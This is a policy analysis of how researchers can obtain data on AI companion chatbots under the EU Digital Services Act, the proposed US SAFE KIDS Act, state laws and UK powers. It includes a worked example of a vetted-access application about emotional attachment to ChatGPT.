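The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and, at their request, spreads it to the public. Conversations with Replika are private, so an app that offered only this kind of chat would not be an online platform even if it had 100 million European users. Character.AI's library of user-made characters probably does meet the definition, as Roblox's user-made games do, but the DSA's platform rules would not necessarily cover its private chats. When the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, the designation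 covered only Channels, which broadcast to the public.

Reddit's designation should help researchers of companion communities most. A nonprofit could request public posts from r/replika or r/MyBoyfriendIsAI without relying on an outside archive that might close. A vetted researcher could ask for the posts that moderators removed, which would solve the problem of moderation bias. Reddit could supply monthly removal counts for each forum and enough removed posts for the researcher to code.

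The researcher would not legally need the moderators' agreement for this. Members may object, as those of r/schizophrenia did, so telling the moderators would still be sensible. The study would also have to concern risks in the EU. Most of these forums are in English and their posts do not show where the writers live, so the application should ask Reddit to estimate how many of the writers are in Europe. The applicant has to find out which regulator decides on the application. PPC Land noticed that the Commission's press release names the Irish regulator for Reddit, while its supervision page, updated the same day, names the Dutch one.

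### ChatGPT's chat function

According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web when it answers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that this counts only people who use the search function. People who talk to a ChatGPT partner are mostly not searching.

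The Act requires OpenAI to assess the risks from its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function arguably counts as one. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers Grok, the chatbot built into X, a designated service.

The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its private messaging, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's duties as a search engine should cover only search. The comparison is fairly weak because Snapchat's private messages pass between people in a separate part of the app, whereas ChatGPT can search the web in the middle of a conversation. Someone might ask their companion to suggest a restaurant, get an answer from the web, and then write about having nobody to go with. Assessing the first reply and ignoring the second would be artificial. Researchers have a reasonable argument, but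 there is no ruling on it yet.

Article 40(12) won't help much here because the conversations are not public. Researchers would need vetted access.

### An example application

Suppose OpenAI has tested a new ChatGPT personality by giving it to some users at random, and a psychologist at a Belgian university wants to know whether the personality makes users more emotionally attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI has already estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, so it would struggle to argue that it cannot count them.

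A request for 100,000 people's conversations would probably fail as disproportionate, but the main comparison needs only four totals, which identify nobody. They are the number of EU users who got each version and the number in each group that OpenAI's software flagged for attachment in a given week. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% would require about 290,000 people per group, which is impossible for a survey but a small test for a company of OpenAI's size.

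The totals depend on the software's accuracy, and it might flag the new personality more often just because that version writes differently. The psychologist would therefore also ask to read some conversations, with names removed, on a secure system. Choosing them at random would waste effort, because if the software missed as many attached users as it caught, 500 random unflagged users would include fewer than one missed case. It would be better to ask for 500 conversations that the software flagged and 500 that it scored just below the cut-off, split evenly between the two versions.

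| Condition | What the psychologist submits |
|---|---|
| Research organisation | Proof of employment, in English or Irish |
| Independence | A declaration covering any payments from AI companies |
| Funding | The funder, the amount and the dates |
| Data security | A data protection impact assessment and a commitment letter from the university |
| Necessity and proportionality | The sample-size calculation, and the reasons why public data, surveys and donated logs would not be enough |
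| Systemic risk | Evidence that attachment can damage mental well-being, and an estimate of how many people in the EU it affects |
| Publication | A promise of a free paper that contains totals and no quotations |

For the fifth row, the psychologist could point out that a group of 300 log donors, as in Karnam and colleagues' study, would be expected to include less than one flagged user. For the sixth row, applying OpenAI's 0.15% rate to its 159.1 million EU search users gives about 240,000 people. This estimate is rough because the rate describes weekly users of the whole product, while the 159.1 million are monthly users of one part.

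The application is weakest on whether Article 40 covers ordinary chat at all. It could include a fallback request, limited to conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web at least once. OpenAI would find that request harder to refuse, but the psychologist would lose many of the conversations that matter most, and the people left in the sample might use ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

### The SAFE KIDS Act

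The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *SAFE KIDS Act*. If Congress passes the bill, it would take effect 180 days later. It would apply to chatbots available to under-18s, however few users they had, so it could cover companion apps that are too small for the European law.

The bill's broad definition of a qualified researcher includes people at universities, nonprofits and independent research groups, and anyone else who can show relevant expertise, if the FTC accepts that their purpose is legitimate. But the available data would be limited. Each company would have to pay for a yearly independent audit of its chatbot's safety for children. The FTC "may" set up a process to give researchers anonymised, aggregated data from these audits. On request, it would also have to provide the auditors'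 testing protocols, statistics covering several companies, anonymised case studies of safety incidents, and data on how well safeguards work.

Researchers would have to agree not to identify any company. They might learn that a third of chatbots failed a test on self-harm, but they could not tell parents which ones. The auditors would use test accounts instead of real conversations, so the data also could not show how many children had received a dangerous reply.

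Real crises would be even harder to study. Companies would have to detect conversations in which a user seemed at risk of suicide, but the bill would bar them from sharing that data with third parties except to send crisis notifications. This would stop companies from selling data about a child in crisis to advertisers, but it would apparently also stop them from sharing it with universities, even with safeguards. Data donation would probably become more important, because the restriction applies to companies and not to users.

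The bill would let anyone, including researchers, report an incident to the company and to the FTC. The FTC would have to define what counts as a reportable incident, but the bill would not require it to publish the reports. The full audit reports would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, though the company and the FTC would publish summaries. The bill would not protect researchers who open their own test accounts.

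### State reports and the FTC inquiry

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies specifically to companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what their protocols are. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data.

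Referral counts can mislead because they depend on how well an app detects suicidal users. Suppose two apps each have a million users, 10,000 of whom express suicidal thoughts in a year. One app recognises 80% of them and the other recognises 10%. If each recognised user gets one referral, the first company reports 8,000 and the second reports 1,000, so the app with worse detection looks safer. A researcher could estimate each app's detection rate by sending both the same suicidal messages from test accounts and measuring how many lead to a referral. Dividing each company's total by its detection rate gives 10,000 for both. The correction would be rough because real messages vary more than scripted ones.

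New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but not an annual report. A Washington State law passed in 2026 requires companies to publish their number of crisis referrals on their websites.

Proposals in Virginia would create a catalogue of incidents. It could show researchers that several similar cases followed the same update, which an annual total would hide. But it would not measure how common incidents are, because it would include only those that someone noticed and reported. Support group membership is selective in a similar way.

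The FTC can demand information without accusing a company of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers: Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did not include Replika's maker. The orders cover how the companies measure and monitor harm before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and how they develop and approve characters.

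The companies' answers to the FTC could include the internal tests that independent researchers want most, but the agency is not allowed to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. A similar inquiry into social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and led to a public report in September 2024. That report described the companies' practices but did not give anyone outside the agency access to their data.

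| Type of disclosure | Example | Who sees the detail | Main gap for a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Crisis referrals in California, from 2027 | Anyone | Crises that the software missed |
| Reports to a regulator | Companies' answers to the FTC | The regulator's staff | Whatever the regulator keeps confidential |
| Audits | Yearly tests under the SAFE KIDS Act, if it passes | The auditor and the FTC | How often real users meet the failures |
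| Researcher access | Article 40(4) of the DSA | Vetted researchers | Services below 45 million EU users |

Only Article 40 lets researchers choose the question, but the others can strengthen an Article 40 application. For example, if a company's published total doubled in the month of an update, a researcher would have a good reason to request the test results for that update.

### Powers in the United Kingdom

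Britain has a law that could open company data but no working scheme. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. The regulations would have to settle who qualifies, what they can request and who decides. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that an expert group gathered evidence for a year and found that researchers still faced significant barriers. The group meant its report to inform policy discussions that were still going on in September 2026.

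Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, gives a practical reason for settling them. Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections for UK users. Without data, nobody outside the company could check whether these measures work. The same problem would arise if a companion app limited teenagers to an hour a day.

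A British scheme might also miss private companions. It would apply to services regulated by the Online Safety Act, which are mainly search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content. Ofcom, the regulator, has said this includes sites where people make chatbots for others to use, so the scheme should cover Character.AI. The Act did not originally cover chatbots that only talk privately to one person and do not search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the rules on illegal content, but this would not automatically give researchers access to their data.

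### The companies' objections

While the Commission was drafting the rules on non-public data, platforms argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers could not be trusted with it. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data, though that does not settle the matter for companion logs. The delegated regulation addresses the legal part of the objection by treating Article 40(4) as a legal obligation under the GDPR, including for sensitive information such as health data, so a company cannot refuse access simply because the GDPR protects its users.

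This does not solve the problem that users, unlike donors, never agreed to let a stranger read their messages and may never know that a vetted researcher has done so. Researchers can best address this by requesting totals first, and conversations only where the totals cannot be interpreted without them, as in the example application. Regulators can also require a secure system that records who viewed which data.

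Companies also worry that competitors could learn from feature tests or from the instructions that shape a chatbot's personality. Under the regulation, these concerns do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as a confidentiality agreement. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that if contracts keep the data within one team, peer reviewers cannot check the findings. A company could partly avoid this problem by letting a second approved team rerun the analysis on the same system.

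The objection that these laws threaten free speech comes mostly from the United States. The House Republicans who presented the decision against X as censorship also called it secret, but the DSA requires such decisions to be published, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* points out. Article 40 does not order anyone to remove a post. Critics have a fair point that regulators may use researchers' findings to press companies to remove more, but without those findings regulators would act on complaints and newspaper stories.

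American courts take a related argument seriously, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The same court found that California probably could not force companies to write reports on the risks their designs posed to children. The risk assessments in the SAFE KIDS Act could face the same challenge. California's requirement that companies report their number of crisis referrals should be easier to defend, because courts give states more room to require plain facts about a product, and the number expresses no opinion about whether the product is harmful.
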